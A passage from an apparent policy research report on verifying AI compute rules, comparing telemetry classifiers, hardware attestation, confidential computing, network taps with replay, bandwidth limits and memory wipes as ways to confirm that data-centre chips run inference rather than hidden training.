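Only about one flag in four would be correct, even though the classifier is right about 97 percent of the time, because the jobs it should flag are so rare that false positives would outnumber correct flags. For nine flags in ten to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.11 percent, nearly thirty times lower than the reported rate.

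This arithmetic treats the published rates as per job, but they are probably per window. Although the text describes predicting held-out runs, a footnote to the headline result lists 26,496 windows from 1,396 runs. With a new window every 15 seconds, each chip is classified 5,760 times a day. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent, a chip that only served customers would set off about 176 a day, and 10,000 such chips would set off nearly 1.8 million.

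Inspectors would sensibly judge a chip on its record over hours or days rather than on a single window, and the large number of verdicts could help them. The family of disguises that is hardest to detect has a detection rate of 42.6 percent. If that rate held for every window, a chip using such a disguise would collect about 2,450 flags in a day, compared with 176 for an honest chip, and would stand out within hours.

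That conclusion assumes that errors occur at random, which they probably don't. A type of inference that resembles training will keep resembling it, so the errors may be concentrated on a few customers. The 42.6 percent is also an average over three variants of the disguise, and one of them might evade detection almost every time. The error rate per job could be far below 3 percent or close to it, and measuring it would require a long trial on real customers' work.

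For now, a flag is better grounds for an inquiry than for a penalty. Under Heim and colleagues' procedure, 3,000 false alarms would mean 3,000 inquiries, though the customer's own declaration might settle many of them. A large cloud provider would find this tedious but manageable. It would be much harder in an agreement between rival states, where each inquiry would amount to an accusation and the accused state would have secrets to protect.

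### When the operator controls the sensors

These results assume that the readings are genuine. That is reasonable when the party being monitored is a cloud tenant, but an operator with its own data centre controls the software that reads the sensors and can report false values.

Rahman and Tajdari list three guarantees that the hardware would have to provide for their results to apply to such an operator. The monitor must read the sensors through a route the operator cannot tamper with. The chip must sign the readings it sends to the verifier, with protection against replaying old readings from an innocent job. The machine must also check at start-up that the monitoring program and its classifier are genuine, so that nobody can substitute a version that labels everything as inference. The paper does not build any of these, so its results show how useful telemetry would be if someone did.

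A verifier might instead bring its own instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary workloads, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computation with 97 percent accuracy on models absent from its training data. The probe took about 10 million samples a second, but accuracy was still about 95 percent when the researchers kept only one sample in 256, so a much cheaper meter might be enough.

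The researchers also tested four ways of disguising training. For each disguise, they trained a classifier on the other three and tested it on the one left out. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth between 48 and 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent after the researchers added a rule that looks for the power dip of the optimizer update. The rule caused some extra false alarms on recordings that they had not used to set it. In the examples they report, the disguised jobs trained between 28 and 69 percent more slowly than an ordinary run.

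An operator cannot forge this signal in software, which is a considerable advantage over the chip's own sensors. But the evidence is still thin, because it comes from one chip and the tests covered only the prompt-reading phase of inference, not text generation. In practice, an inspection regime would also need someone to fit the probes, protect them from tampering and probably keep staff on site.

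*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, by Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), makes the more pessimistic assumption that the verifier can trust neither the chip nor its host computer. The verifier sends the chip puzzles and times the replies. Three of the four types keep different parts of the processor busy, so a chip that is secretly running something else answers late. The fourth tests memory. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of the chip's fast memory with random data, then at unpredictable moments asks for a calculation that uses all of it. If the operator has moved the data out to make room for a large model, the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late on an H100, which is easy to detect even over a network.

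This is a clever way to check a machine whose reports may be false, but it only measures whether the chip is busy or its memory is full. The researchers tested the puzzles only against inference jobs and give no false-positive or false-negative rates, so the work does not amount to a training detector. The memory test also requires the operator to give up most of the chip's memory, and a dishonest operator could solve the puzzles on an identical spare chip. The method seems best suited to confirming that chips their owner has declared idle really are idle.

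A verifier who can tolerate a large slowdown can get more detailed readings. In *Wave*, Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026) used Nvidia's debugging tools to record what the chip does during each small piece of a program. By Rahman and Tajdari's account, the method identifies families of inference job with 87 to 93 percent accuracy but adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time, so an hour's work takes between 13 and 54 hours. That is too slow to run continuously, but a spot check on one thousandth of the work would add only 1.2 to 5.3 percent. Identifying the kind of inference a chip is doing is also closer to what an allowlist of models would require.

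### What "training" reveals about research

A classifier that reliably distinguished training from inference would be nearly sufficient for an inference-only rule, but less useful for other rules a verifier might enforce. Even a perfect classifier would not flag the research agents themselves, or chips that only generate attempts for reinforcement learning, because both run inference.

Experiments are a better target, since nearly all of them involve some training, and a modest experiment fits on the eight-chip machines where detection was strongest. Detection was weak on single chips, which Rahman and Tajdari consider much less important. They are right about giant runs, where a disguise that halves the speed means paying for twice as many chips, but a research experiment can take longer instead. An experiment of 10^21 FLOP, enough to develop about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue,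 would take one H100 about 29 days at the rate used earlier. With the slowdowns that Gargiulo and Kulp measured, it would take roughly 40 to 94 days, and a company could run hundreds of such experiments side by side. Whether they would stay hidden for that long depends on how errors add up over thousands of windows, which is still unsettled.

Classification is also too coarse to support a tight cap on experiment compute. If 10,000 H100s only serve customers but the classifier mistakes 3.06 percent of their work for training, the verifier will record the equivalent of 306 chips training around the clock. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, that is about 10^22 FLOP falsely counted as experiments every day, ten times the 10^21 FLOP that Barnett's example would allow in a month.

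Even a correct flag does not show whether an experiment is forbidden or permitted. The sensors record only the physical effects of the computation, not its purpose, which is why customers concerned about privacy might accept them. Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider cannot check finer details of a job, such as the training data or model design, without access to the customer's code or data. They saw confidential computing as the alternative, in which the hardware would let a customer prove one such detail while keeping the rest hidden.

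## Proving what a chip is running with attestation and confidential computing

In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it has loaded, which others can check at a distance. Confidential computing runs code on data inside a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Nvidia has offered both since the H100, for customers who want evidence that the protection is on before they send a secret model to a rented machine. A verifier checking compliance with AI rules could use the same evidence. The signature can be stronger evidence of what a chip is doing than power readings, and close to proof, if the verifier knows exactly which facts it covers.

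### From a factory key to a signed report

Nvidia publishes few details of how attestation works inside its chips. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the H100's attestation procedure from intercepted messages, open-source drivers and patents.

Attestation starts in the factory, where Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each chip. Only a security processor on the chip can access this key. Nvidia also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia product.

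At power-on, the chip runs a small program that nobody can change after manufacture. It checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, and the same check repeats for each later piece. The chip also computes a hash of each component, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the component changes. Engineers call these hashes measurements, and the process measured boot. The chip then combines its factory key with some of the measurements to derive an attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports. Altered firmware would therefore produce a different attestation key.

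The verifier's software checks the chain of certificates back to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, so that a corrupted driver cannot supply a false one, and checks with an Nvidia service that every certificate is still valid. It also sends the chip a nonce, a random number it has never used before. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how the chip includes the nonce in its report and signs the report with the attestation key, which prevents an operator from reusing an earlier report. The report also contains 64 measurement records and identifies the driver and firmware versions.

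The last step is to compare the measurements with reference values, the hashes that unmodified components should have. Nvidia signs files of these values and hosts them outside its customers' systems. If any measurement doesn't match, the chip fails the check. Customers can run the comparison themselves or send the evidence to an Nvidia cloud service, which returns a signed result.

Nvidia designs the chip, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and can also decide whether the chip passes attestation. A bank renting chips may not mind this, but a Chinese inspector checking an American laboratory would be trusting an American company at every step.

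Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the statements a verdict can contain, including whether the nonce matched, the chip's model and identifier, its driver and firmware versions, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. None of them concerns the customer's program, the AI model it runs or the number of operations.

The evidence about the program comes from the CPU that controls the GPU, so a verifier needs a report from each. Intel describes its own service and Nvidia's as independent verifiers for the two parts. Recent Intel and AMD processors can run a confidential virtual machine, a protected environment with its own operating system, and measure the software that starts it. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the machine's disk and releases the key only if these measurements match values recorded in advance,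 so the disk stays locked if someone has altered the operating system's core or start-up files.

### What the signature covers

A valid report is easy to over-read. It supports some of the following claims much better than others.

| Claim | Does attestation prove it? | What else the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| This chip is genuine | Yes, if its factory key is still secret | Trust in Nvidia's keys |
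| This code was loaded | Yes, for the software measured at start-up | A record of code loaded later |
| This code is training or inference | No | A review of the code, or a monitor that watches it run |
| No other chips were used | No | A complete inventory of chips and their work |

Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. This matters a great deal for automated research because agents write and run new programs all day, and a hash of the operating system and standard tools stays the same whatever they write. One remedy is to extend the signed record to cover what is loaded later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an approach from the company EQTY Lab in which keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the initial software and a session key, which then signs any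 code or data loaded afterwards for training. An auditor with the full logs can then check what the machine ran.

Proof of which program a chip has loaded can sometimes also prove that the chip is only running inference. If the verifier has reviewed a serving program, found no way to train a model with it, and knows that the machine will run nothing else, the program's hash is enough. This would be much stronger evidence than a classifier's verdict. It would suit a company that only serves customers, but not a research cluster, whose standard software can both train and run models. The verifier would also have to ensure that the model's weights stay fixed, because otherwise a chip generating attempts for reinforcement learning would pass the check.

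Attestation covers only the chips that a verifier asks to attest. A company could produce valid reports for 10,000 chips while running another 1,000 unattested chips in a different building. The reports also do not show where a chip is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out, so location checks need a separate method.

### Inside the protected area

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how the protection extends from the CPU to the GPU. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's administrators never have. To send data to the GPU, the driver encrypts it and places it in a shared staging area. The GPU fetches the data from there and decrypts it into its own protected memory. Each message carries a tag that reveals any alteration, and both sides keep a running count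 to detect repeated messages. Newer systems can encrypt the link directly and skip the staging area.

The GPU has to decrypt data to compute with it, so a firewall blocks the host's access to it. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading every control register that an H100 exposes to its host, about 4.2 million reads. Turning protection on cut the share of fields that returned values from 7.94 percent to 0.02 percent. Nvidia does not document the purpose of the 1,042 fields that remained readable. The researchers also found that the channel for commands to the GPU encrypts their contents but not the bookkeeping data around them, so someone who controls the host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands, though not rewrite them.

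Large AI jobs need many chips, and confidential computing has been extended to groups of chips in stages. On Hopper, the H100's generation, eight chips can share one protected virtual machine, but the fast NVLink connections between them are unencrypted. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts those links too. Nvidia extends the protection to a full rack of 72 GPUs with its Vera Rubin platform. A cluster of 100,000 chips would still consist of about 1,400 such racks, and the verifier would have to establish which of them were working together. Even one rack is hard to attest. One of the challenges listed for a talk on Nvidia's attestation in the CC Summit (2026) programme is treating dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one trusted system.

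Confidential computing slows AI workloads modestly. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who both work for Confidential.ai, a company in the field, ran identical jobs with protection on and off on a machine with eight B200s. Inference slowed by about 1 to 3 percent when well configured, and by 30 to 40 percent with standard, unadjusted software. Training on eight chips slowed by 10 to 13 percent.

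Most of the avoidable slowdown came from sending commands to the GPU. The CPU sends a GPU its work as a stream of small programs, and protection added about 12 microseconds to each one sent. In a test that imitated text generation by sending 181 programs per step, a step took 2.41 times as long with protection as without it. When the software bundled the whole step into one command, the ratio fell to 1.04. Bundling does not reduce the main slowdown in training, which comes from encrypted traffic between chips.

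Nvidia's own figures for inference are similar. The table accompanying its headline claim of 98 percent of normal performance shows throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent on a newer machine, some exceeding the 2 percent that the headline implies. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation takes, or test jobs that span several machines, as frontier training does.

### From a signed report to a workload declaration

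Attestation establishes that a known chip started with known software. To learn about a workload, the verifier also needs a description of it and a reason to believe that description. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware-backed workload certificates that would provide both. Under this scheme, secure boot guarantees that the cluster's AI chips and CPUs always run approved system software, which examines each job.

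When the prover loads a job, it declares in a set format whether the job is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, training data and users' data. It does not have to describe the code, because the system software can read the code directly.

The system software then compares the declaration with the code and with what happens as the job runs. For example, chips that train a model together repeatedly combine their results, so the numbers the prover declared as weights should be included in that exchange. The software can also check whether the job obeys the rule, for instance by looking at the result of a required safety test. Finally, the chip signs a certificate, which might attest that particular code and data produced a particular model, or that a particular model produced a given output. The verifier could learn as little as whether the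 job passed or failed.

Linked certificates might expose reinforcement learning that an operator has split across separate machines. If one certificate identifies the weights a training job has just produced, and another shows a second group of chips loading those weights and sending its outputs back to the training job, the verifier can recognise the two jobs as a single training loop.

All this depends on the check being hard to fool, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. A prover could hide forbidden weights inside harmless-looking output, or submit "training" code that copies in weights computed elsewhere. Research code probably makes the problem worse, because agents keep changing it and it is often unusual. A checker strict enough to catch every trick might reject much of a laboratory's legitimate work.

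A prover could also run a forbidden job and delete its certificate. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to expose this:

- Each chip keeps a secure count of the certificates it has issued, or stores the certificates themselves.
- The chips stay powered on continuously and hold the certificates in memory, with evidence that nobody has restarted them.
- The computing time on all the certificates has to add up to what the prover's known chips could have delivered.
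- A chip loses some of its functions unless the verifier confirms receipt of its certificates, which is a form of offline licensing.

An operator might also secretly add unapproved chips to a cluster, and these chips could exchange data without recording it. Approved chips could guard against this by requiring a certificate from every chip they connect to.

Baker and colleagues designed the scheme for rules covering thousands of chips running for months. A chip could certify a three-day experiment just as well, but detecting that one such certificate was missing would require far more exact accounting.

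### Shavit's snapshots, and what has followed

The idea that chips should keep evidence for an inspector goes back to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It proposes that a chip's firmware briefly pause the chip at random moments, copy the part of the model in its memory to storage, and compute a hash of the copy. The timing must be random because an operator who knew it could swap in innocuous weights just beforehand.

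The company would also keep a training transcript for each run, with its settings, data and intermediate weights. For every logged hash, it would have to produce a transcript that leads to the hashed weights, and the verifier would check the transcript by recomputing a sample of the training steps. A forged transcript would have to lead to the same very large set of weights.

Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to confirm that the company had reported their logs and had not tampered with them. Shavit calculates how many chips they need to see in each monitoring period:

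s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−fM)))] × (M ÷ T)

Here s is the number of chips, p is the desired chance of catching a forbidden run, and H is the size of the run in FLOP. The 
number of FLOP each chip performs per day is a, the number of chips the company owns is C, and the length of the run in days is T. Each chip takes an average of f snapshots per day, and the monitoring period lasts M days. H ÷ (aTC) is the share of the company's chips that the run occupied, and 1 − e^(−fM) is the chance that a given one of those chips took at least one snapshot during the monitoring period.

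Suppose inspectors want a 90 percent chance of catching a training run within 30 days, and chips take one snapshot every ten days on average. For a company with 100,000 H100s, catching a run the size of GPT-3 (3.14 × 10^23 FLOP) would require about 24,300 chip inspections a year. Catching a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would require 771. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could cover runs of 10^25 FLOP worldwide, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

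Shavit did not design the scheme for small experiments, but the same reasoning can be applied to them. At the rate used earlier, an experiment of 10^21 FLOP occupies eight H100s for 3.6 days, and each chip has about a 30 percent chance of taking a snapshot in that time. If the company concealed the logs, inspectors would have to examine about 82 percent of its chips for a 90 percent chance of finding a trace of the experiment. A secret research programme would be much easier to catch. If the company hid a hundred such experiments on different chips, inspecting 1 percent of its chips would give the same chance of finding at least one of them.

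Shavit acknowledged that there was no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or doing something unrelated, such as modelling the climate. Some chips would have to be exempt until someone found a way. Telemetry classifiers have since made it easier to distinguish training from other work, but they can't detect every disguised workload.

Other parts of the idea now exist as prototypes. Like EQTY Lab, the company Mithril Security has worked on signed records of how a model was trained. *PAL*M* (2026) uses confidential virtual machines and protected GPUs to attest properties of large generative models. For older GPUs with no protection of their own, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses a trusted program on a protected CPU to recompute samples of the GPU's work.

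*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that is probably the most similar to Shavit's transcript, though it was built to make published machine-learning results easier to trust. At every update, the system records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after, along with a hash of the data, and adds them to a signed chain. It then replays a random selection of updates. On a model with 2 billion weights, this increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent. However, the practical version protects its signatures with obfuscated software, on the assumption that the trainer cannot reverse-engineer it. That assumption may be reasonable for researchers competing on a leaderboard, but it would be much harder to rely on with a company or state that has a strong motive to cheat.

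These systems help a developer prove facts about the runs it chooses to record. Shavit's random snapshots would also catch runs the developer would rather not record, but catching them requires control of the firmware on every chip.

### A monitor inside the protected area

Confidential computing hides a customer's work from its cloud provider, the party that Heim and colleagues wanted to enlist as a monitor. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Nvidia's chips disable their performance counters in protected mode because the readings could reveal what a customer is doing. Remote-management tools get only anonymous information about the card's health.

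With confidential computing, the provider still has its billing and power records. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing left energy use unchanged or slightly lower, so an external power meter such as Gargiulo and Kulp's might still work. The meter's classifier would probably need new training examples, because encryption changes the timing of a job.

Governments could ban confidential computing for large customers, but this would also remove a defence against the theft of model weights. The proposed alternative is to put an attested monitor inside the protected area. The customer and the verifier first inspect the monitor's code and agree on what it may report. Measured boot then records the code's hash along with the rest of the system software, so the verifier can confirm that the agreed version is running. The monitor reads the customer's work unencrypted but sends out only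 a short signed result, so the customer knows how little information can leave.

Baker and colleagues describe two variations. In the first, the verifier could run its own tests in the protected area without fully disclosing them, which would make them harder to game. In the second, the system software could sign a log for the verifier to examine later. The UK AI Security Institute has already piloted confidential safety evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology.

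An attested monitor would meet two of the three conditions that Rahman and Tajdari set for trusting telemetry from an operator's own machines. The third, a tamper-proof route from the sensors to the monitor, would still be needed. Customers normally control everything inside their own virtual machine, so they could stop or deceive a monitor that ran there as an ordinary program. The monitor would have to run beneath the customer's operating system but still inside the protected area. If it relied on performance counters, Nvidia would also have to make them available to it, which the company currently does only in a mode for software developers.

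For automated research, the most useful feature of such a monitor is its ability to read prompts and outputs, which content screening requires. Attestation would also partly address Scher's concern about proving that the screening covers every job, since it could prove this for each machine that reports, but not for machines that don't. Customers would have to accept a program that reads everything they send, even if it passes on very little.

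### When the prover owns the building

In 2025, academic researchers used physical access to machines to break attestation guarantees, so a prover who physically controls the machines may be able to produce valid signatures for false reports. Nvidia's white paper excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats that confidential computing addresses. Attestation remains good evidence about cloud tenants, who rarely get near the hardware, but a company or state with its own data centre can spend months attacking a chip.

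Shavit anticipated this difficulty, which is one reason the 2023 scheme includes inspections. Most physical attacks damage a chip in ways that are hard to hide from a later inspection, especially if the chip is in a tamper-evident enclosure. Attestation would be the routine check, and inspectors would look for signs that someone had defeated it.

Some attacks need no physical access. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and hardware root-of-trust technologies. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with an update, but a flaw in the silicon may be permanent, in which case millions of chips might need replacing. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips will withstand a determined state. They see a case for moving verification to separate devices, which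 engineers could design for security alone and replace without discarding the AI chips.

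## Checking a cluster from outside the chip

If an AI chip's own security features cannot withstand a determined state, a verifier can treat the chip as suspect and rely on other equipment. That equipment goes on the network cables or in a small separate cluster, so inspectors could add it to existing data centres. Current proposals draw on four methods: limits on network bandwidth, network taps with replay, memory wipes, and zero-knowledge proofs. All four appear in *AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Its recommended programme, Plan A, uses them to confirm that monitored chips run inference and do not train.

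Plan A also gives a rough idea of how well the methods need to work. At the optimistic end of its estimates, states could limit unmonitored chips to 0.1 percent of the world's AI compute. If the methods slowed training on the monitored chips a thousandfold, those chips would contribute about as much training as the unmonitored ones, so slowing it further would gain little.

| Method | Equipment | What the verifier sees | Secrets at risk | Cost to inference |
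|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth limit | A throttle on each rack's network link | That the throttle is in place | Almost none | Small for text, larger for video |
| Taps and replay | Optical splitters, hashing devices, a sealed replay cluster | Hashes, and a verdict on each sample | Algorithms and user data, if the replay cluster leaks | From almost nothing to 74 percent of throughput |
| Memory wipe | A minimal operating system and a link for timed challenges | Answers to the challenges | Almost none | About 43 minutes per wipe, or a day with disks |
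| Zero-knowledge proof | Proving software, plus a record of inputs and outputs | Proofs about sampled outputs | Few, if the proof system is sound | About a million times the normal cost of each output proved |

### Limits on bandwidth

Racks of AI chips usually connect to two networks. The backend carries weight updates between racks during training, and the frontend carries prompts and answers. Inference can mostly do without the backend if the software keeps each conversation's key-value cache (the model's stored intermediate results) within one rack. Plan A would therefore physically remove the backend. But the frontend may have about a quarter of the backend's capacity, which is still plenty for training, so the verifier would also have to throttle each rack's frontend link.

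A rack that serves text probably sends and receives a few megabytes per second, so a limit of 10 MB/s might be acceptable. Training would suffer much more, because the racks have to share a correction for every weight. For a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, a single update would take:

10^12 bytes ÷ 10^7 bytes/s = 10^5 seconds ≈ 28 hours

If the chips could otherwise complete a training step every ten seconds, conventional training would run about 10,000 times slower.

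Low-communication training removes most of that slowdown. Groups of chips train separate copies of a model for a while and then exchange compressed updates. A simple extrapolation from a public model with 72 billion weights suggests that training a trillion-weight model at 10 MB/s would be only about ten times slower than normal. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated training over ordinary internet connections of 12.5 MB/s and found that it cost about three times as much as training in one place. Both estimates are far below a thousandfold slowdown, but they extrapolate published experiments well beyond the scale at which anyone has run them, and Rahman modelled small groups of chips rather than full racks.

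Reinforcement learning is even harder to slow this way because much of it is inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, which is based on about a week of investigation, concludes that current prototypes would probably be ineffective for this reason.

Some designs restrict where data can go as well as how fast it moves. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes limiting the traffic of each small group of chips and sending every request to a randomly chosen group, which makes it harder for the groups to cooperate on training. Scher and Thiergart describe letting data flow only one way between chips. If some chips hold a model's early layers and others its later layers, inference only sends data forwards, whereas training also sends corrections back. They expect this to require custom networking equipment and are unsure how easily an operator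 could bypass it.

Bandwidth limits are attractive mainly for privacy, since the verifier learns nothing about the traffic. But they suit some products less well than others. Video generation sends out far more data than text, and agents that watch a computer screen take in far more. A company that sells either would need a higher limit, and some of the extra capacity could carry weight updates.

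### Taps and replay

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on the forum LessWrong, explains how taps could let a verifier check a cluster's work without reading most of it. The draft proposes passive splitters that divert some of the light in each optical fibre to simple devices that nobody can reprogram. These devices hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the traffic itself and a manifest listing which part belongs to which job.

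The verifier later picks some of the hashes to audit. *If you can't trust then verify* describes this happening thousands of times a day, and the verifier may choose hashes using the manifest or at random. The operator has to bring the corresponding data into a sealed audit environment inside its own building. Computers there confirm that the data matches the hash, run the job again and report the result in an agreed format.

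*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the tap in more detail for clusters that serve outside customers. According to the *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a gateway on the network link scrubs the traffic to remove hidden messages, then copies and hashes it.

In these designs, neither side has to trust the other's processors. Each side supplies its own, the two sets check each other's results, and both sides inspect only the simple optical parts. The LessWrong draft recommends this because it is so hard to prove that a complex chip has no hidden flaw. It notes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The draft aims for a system that costs less than 10 percent as much as the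 hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent, and takes weeks or months to deploy. The design still has to go through laboratory testing.

The verifier can leave most of the work unchecked because cheating on any scale takes many computations. If the verifier replays each computation with probability p, the chance of catching at least one of n illicit computations is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A verifier that replays one computation in 1,000 has a 63 percent chance of catching an operator who runs 1,000 illicit computations, and a 95 percent chance of catching one who runs 3,000. A replay cluster with 1 percent of the data centre's compute could sustain that rate even at a tenth of the normal efficiency.

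This is strict enough to matter for research experiments. Suppose a typical computation generates a 10,000-token answer with a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, which takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP. An operator who used 500,000 such computations as cover for a 10^21 FLOP experiment could expect about 500 of them to be replayed.

But the formula applies only to computations that leave a trace in the recorded traffic. A chip could answer customers correctly and also run a hidden job, since generating text typically uses less than half of the chip's arithmetic capacity. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* acknowledges that its taps don't directly prevent hidden workloads and are meant to stop the results from getting out. This protects well against someone secretly training a frontier model, whose weights fill terabytes, but less well against research, because an experiment's useful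 result may be a single number showing that a new method worked.

More equipment could narrow this gap. Taps on the backend network would record the data that chips exchange during a job. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters and other sensors for compute accounting, to estimate the total compute that the declared jobs should add up to. They list analysing tapped data and modelling power use as open research problems.

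A replay could also fail because of cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. The LessWrong draft proposes that the two sides agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches and how many faults to tolerate, since an operator or a piece of equipment could use deliberate faults to send the verifier information one bit at a time.

### Getting the same answer twice

Replay works best if the same job gives exactly the same result each time, but on AI chips it often doesn't. The chips round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. If they rounded to three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice would give 100, but adding the two small numbers first would give 100.8, which rounds to 101. A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order. The differences are tiny, but one may change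 a word in an answer, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

An auditor could accept approximate matches, but a dishonest operator could then hide messages within the permitted differences. The usual alternative is software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size. Estimates of what this costs vary enormously:

- *EigenAI* (2026) reports that answers took only about 1.8 percent longer.
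- Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, cites a throughput loss of about 20 percent for a version from the company Thinking Machines Lab, and minimal overhead for DeepSeek's V4 models.
- *LLM-42* (2026) found that throughput fell by 56 percent when one request out of eleven required an exactly repeatable answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower software.
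- Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, measured losses of up to 74 percent.

The low figures probably come from software that engineers have tuned closely to particular models and chips. Zhao and colleagues also offer a faster fix, which keeps the standard software and pads every batch to the same size while the model generates text. In one example, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with the slower software and 32.6 with padding.

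Some existing products also don't produce exactly repeatable results. *Vosti* (2026) tested the repeatability modes of two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. In both, changing how the program divided and scheduled the work still produced mismatches.

Cankaya avoids the slowdown by leaving the software unmodified and recording how it ran. In tests on several kinds of Nvidia chip, results were identical to the last bit if the chip model, software versions, number format, division of work among chips and batch size stayed the same. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Of these five conditions, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the operator has to log just one extra number for each pass through the model. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the rounding of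 four Nvidia chip models, so an auditor would not necessarily need the same hardware.

If this works in large commercial systems, rounding errors could be used as evidence of hidden requests. An operator that secretly added its own request to a customer's batch would change the batch size, and often the rounding of the customer's answer too. This wouldn't expose every hidden request. Cankaya found that some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, sometimes gave identical results.

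### Who owns the replay machines

If the verifier supplies the replay machines, it can be confident about which program they run, but the operator has to worry about what they might leak. Suppose physical isolation limits any leak to one kilobit per second. A trillion-weight model at one byte per weight would take about 250 years to leak, but a 10-kilobyte description of a new training algorithm would take only 80 seconds. That is a serious objection for companies whose advantage lies in their algorithms. The prompts and answers under audit may be sensitive as well.

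If the operator supplies the machines, its secrets are safer, but the verifier can no longer rely on the machines to show which code is running. The verifier can still measure how much data goes in and out and limit how much computing the machines can do. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes a test based on such properties.

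The operator first commits to a fixed set of weights and inference code. It then divides the cluster's traffic into units, each pairing an input with the output it led to. The workload is "compartmentalized" if every unit stays within set limits on input size, output size and the compute needed to produce the output from the input, starting from the fixed weights.

Inference fits within such limits. A million tokens of text take up about 2 MB, at two bytes per token, and the fixed model can reproduce its answer from that text alone. Training doesn't fit, because every step begins with weights that earlier steps have changed. To reproduce a step late in the run, the replay machine would need the state of the training at that point, meaning the current weights and the optimizer's records. A common method of training keeps two extra numbers for each weight. For a model with a trillion weights,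 with two bytes for each weight and four for each extra number, the state comes to:

2 TB + 8 TB = 10 TB

A model twice as large would need 20 TB. The input for a single training step would therefore be 5 to 10 million times the 2 MB that inference needs. The replay machine could instead repeat the whole run from the beginning, but a run on a trillion tokens requires a million times as much text as the inference example, and far more compute.

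Even if an operator compressed 10 TB of training state a hundredfold, the result would still be 50,000 times too large. Reuter and colleagues argue that no data centre could pass their protocols while running frontier training, even with training algorithms designed to cheat. If they are right, compartmentalization is the most attractive way to enforce an inference-only rule on large runs, because the operator can keep its code, weights and customers' conversations private.

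Their claim is about frontier training, and the margin is much smaller for experiments. By the same calculation, a model the size of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, has a training state of 15 GB, or 7,500 times the 2 MB limit. The largest models Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million weights, so their training state would be only about 150 times the limit. Raising the input limit to allow for video would reduce these margins further.

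### Memory wipes

A memory wipe overwrites everything a machine has stored, so a hidden training job loses any progress it hasn't saved elsewhere. The verifier needs evidence that the operator did the wipe, and Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a test for this called a proof of secure erasure. The verifier sends a short starting number, and the machine uses it to calculate enough further numbers to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply. Each number depends on a long chain of earlier ones, so a machine that had kept other data in place of some of these numbers could not recalculate them in time. All the connected machines have to take the test at once, because the operator could otherwise move data from one to another.

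The company wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. It then measured the speed of the calculations on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and scaled the results up to one tray of a GB200, a newer Nvidia system. Wiping the tray without disks would take about 43 minutes.

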